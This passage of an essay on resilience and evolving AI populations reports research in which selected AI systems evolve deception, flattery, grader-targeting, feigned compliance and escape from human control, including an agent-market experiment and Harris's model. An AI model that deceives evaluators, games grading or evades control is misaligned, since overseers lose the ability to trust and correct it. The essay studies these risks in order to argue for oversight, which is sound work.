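Average resilience can also hide who is made worse off to achieve it. MathisonSlee and colleagues mention a study in which better adaptation to drought in one place reduced resilience in another, and a fishery where people's adaptation reduced the resilience of the environment. Walker and colleagues cite work on a similar trade-off, in which greater robustness to economic uncertainty brought greater vulnerability to ecological uncertainty. An AI system that kept a national electricity grid stable by always cutting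 off the same poor districts first would make the grid more resilient, but not for the people in those districts.

According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Who's got the power?* (2017), Thomas Hahn and Björn Nykvist tested some of the criticisms against 183 published papers. They found that a third of the papers treated adaptation as something people do intentionally. They concluded that the field does not ignore conflict and strategy, and that researchers often study networks of people trying to change existing power structures. But two thirds of the papers used "adaptability" in a way that implied some outcomes were desirable, often without saying for whom.

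This disproves the claim that resilience researchers never consider people's intentions, but a third is not a large share. In a wider set of 798 papers, only 44 mentioned power in the title, abstract or keywords, while 198 mentioned transformation. This count misses papers that discuss power only in the main text, so it probably understates the attention power gets. It still suggests that researchers have written much more about transformation than about who has the power to cause or prevent it. *The need for general adaptive capacity*, which analyses resilience using complex systems theory, acknowledges that its approach doesn't address whether resilience is good.

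The critique is a minor problem for narrow uses of resilience. An engineer can specify that a city's hospitals must have electricity throughout a three-day storm, for patients in every district, and then test whether the backup generators are adequate. The critique is a much bigger problem for a single resilience score for a civilization, because people disagree about what the civilization is for. That disagreement is a large part of the case for keeping options open, so a measure of those options shouldn't assume that the goal is for present institutions to survive.

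### When AI systems evolve

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies training as the most prominent selection pressure on today's most powerful AI systems. It adds that selection by developers and users, who replace agents that perform badly, could become more important. A civilization could therefore contain a fast-evolving population of AI agents whose success depends on something other than what people want.

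In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI systems spread in open environments and human control erodes. They warn that even very simple self-copying programs reliably evolve cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystem scenarios.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the danger is further off. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he compares the present situation to domestication. Farmers have bred animals to be docile, and AI developers can likewise select for obedience and non-aggression, even in a ruthless market. He agrees that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that selection for usefulness produces AI that flatters its users and doesn't try to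 dominate them. The danger would then be AI that confirms people's unrealistic beliefs and makes them more extreme. Even this milder outcome would reduce optionality, because people who hear only agreement are less likely to reconsider which future they want.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding AI can go wrong even under human control, because breeders judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. A system that fails disastrously once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests, but would fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Müller and colleagues also see a trade-off between usefulness and control. Farmers could breed woollier sheep without making them harder to fence in, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, which may help it escape.

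The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows how breeding can go wrong without any escape. They gave arithmetic problems to 20 agents that ran on the same Claude model and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text) they produced. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, using reworded versions of the most profitable survivors' instructions. The agents never learned the rules or how well they had done.

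After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the first market and fallen from 37% to 10% in the second, although nobody had rewarded wrong answers. At the start, the average agent in the second market used 309 tokens per problem, so it lost about 209 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. Instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" saved money by cutting out the working that led to correct answers. When the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy tended, if anything, to rise, so selection caused the fall. Selection also reduced variety, and in eight of the second market's ten runs, every remaining agent descended from a single founder.

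The experiment used one model, one kind of problem and an extreme pricing rule, so it shows only that this can happen. Customers would quickly notice wrong arithmetic, but they might miss a similar decline in legal research or policy advice, where checking an answer can take almost as long as producing it.

In Harris's mathematical model, AI systems design their successors and humans decide how much computing power each one gets. He proved that if deceiving the human evaluators gets an AI system more resources, selection will favour both real ability and deception. For example, a system with a real value of 7 that can make itself look 3 points better will beat an honest system worth 8.

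Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. This would remove one opportunity for deception, but it isn't enough. The token count in the second market was objective and still selected for wrong answers, because it left out what customers needed. OpenAI's agents targeted the grading system. A safe criterion would have to cover everything that matters, and the AI would have to be unable to tamper with it.

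Lo and Zhao raise the more hopeful possibility that AI systems might evolve to help people because they need people's help. Copies of one model share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable them all. If people then restore the copies that were helpful, helping people makes the whole lineage more likely to survive.

In an invented example, each copy that works only for itself leaves three new copies in a normal year, and each copy that helps people leaves two. In one year out of ten, a shared fault wipes out the selfish copies, but people restore the helpful ones, which again leave two each. A lineage with no helpers dies out at the first fault, and one with only helpers doubles every year. A lineage in which 30% of the copies help grows fastest in the long run, by a factor of about 2.3 a year.

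Suppose selfish copies can recover too, either because people restore some by mistake or because the AI can repair itself. Once each selfish copy leaves an average of half a copy after a fault, a quarter of what each helper leaves, the lineage does best with no helpers.

Lo and Zhao find other ways this arrangement can fail. A growing AI population can spread people's limited help too thinly to matter. People may stop checking which AI systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Penalties don't reliably solve the problem, since strong penalties can favour AI systems that only appear to comply when evaluation is imperfect. Even when selection favours some helpfulness, AI systems may not help enough for humans to survive. These are model results, not forecasts, but they are a good reason to keep AI dependent on human support and to get better at judging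 which systems deserve it.

The strictest remedy, centralized human control over AI reproduction, could let one government decide everyone's future. Müller and colleagues want this control to be "absolute and complete", in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. A world power would meet that requirement if it trained one AGI to enforce its constitution forever and allowed no other AI to reproduce. It would be safer to require several independent bodies to approve the copying of a dangerous system, and to give each of them the power to stop it. Approvals would be slower, but no government could decide everyone's future alone through this control.

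*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators carry out an "evolvability risk assessment", which would examine whether the whole system around a model can evolve, as well as what the model can do. An assessor could look for variation, inheritance and selection, as in a study of institutions, but would hope to find less of them outside human control. The results for AI and for institutions would have to stay separate, because if they were added together, AI systems that were getting better at escaping control would raise the civilization's evolvability score.
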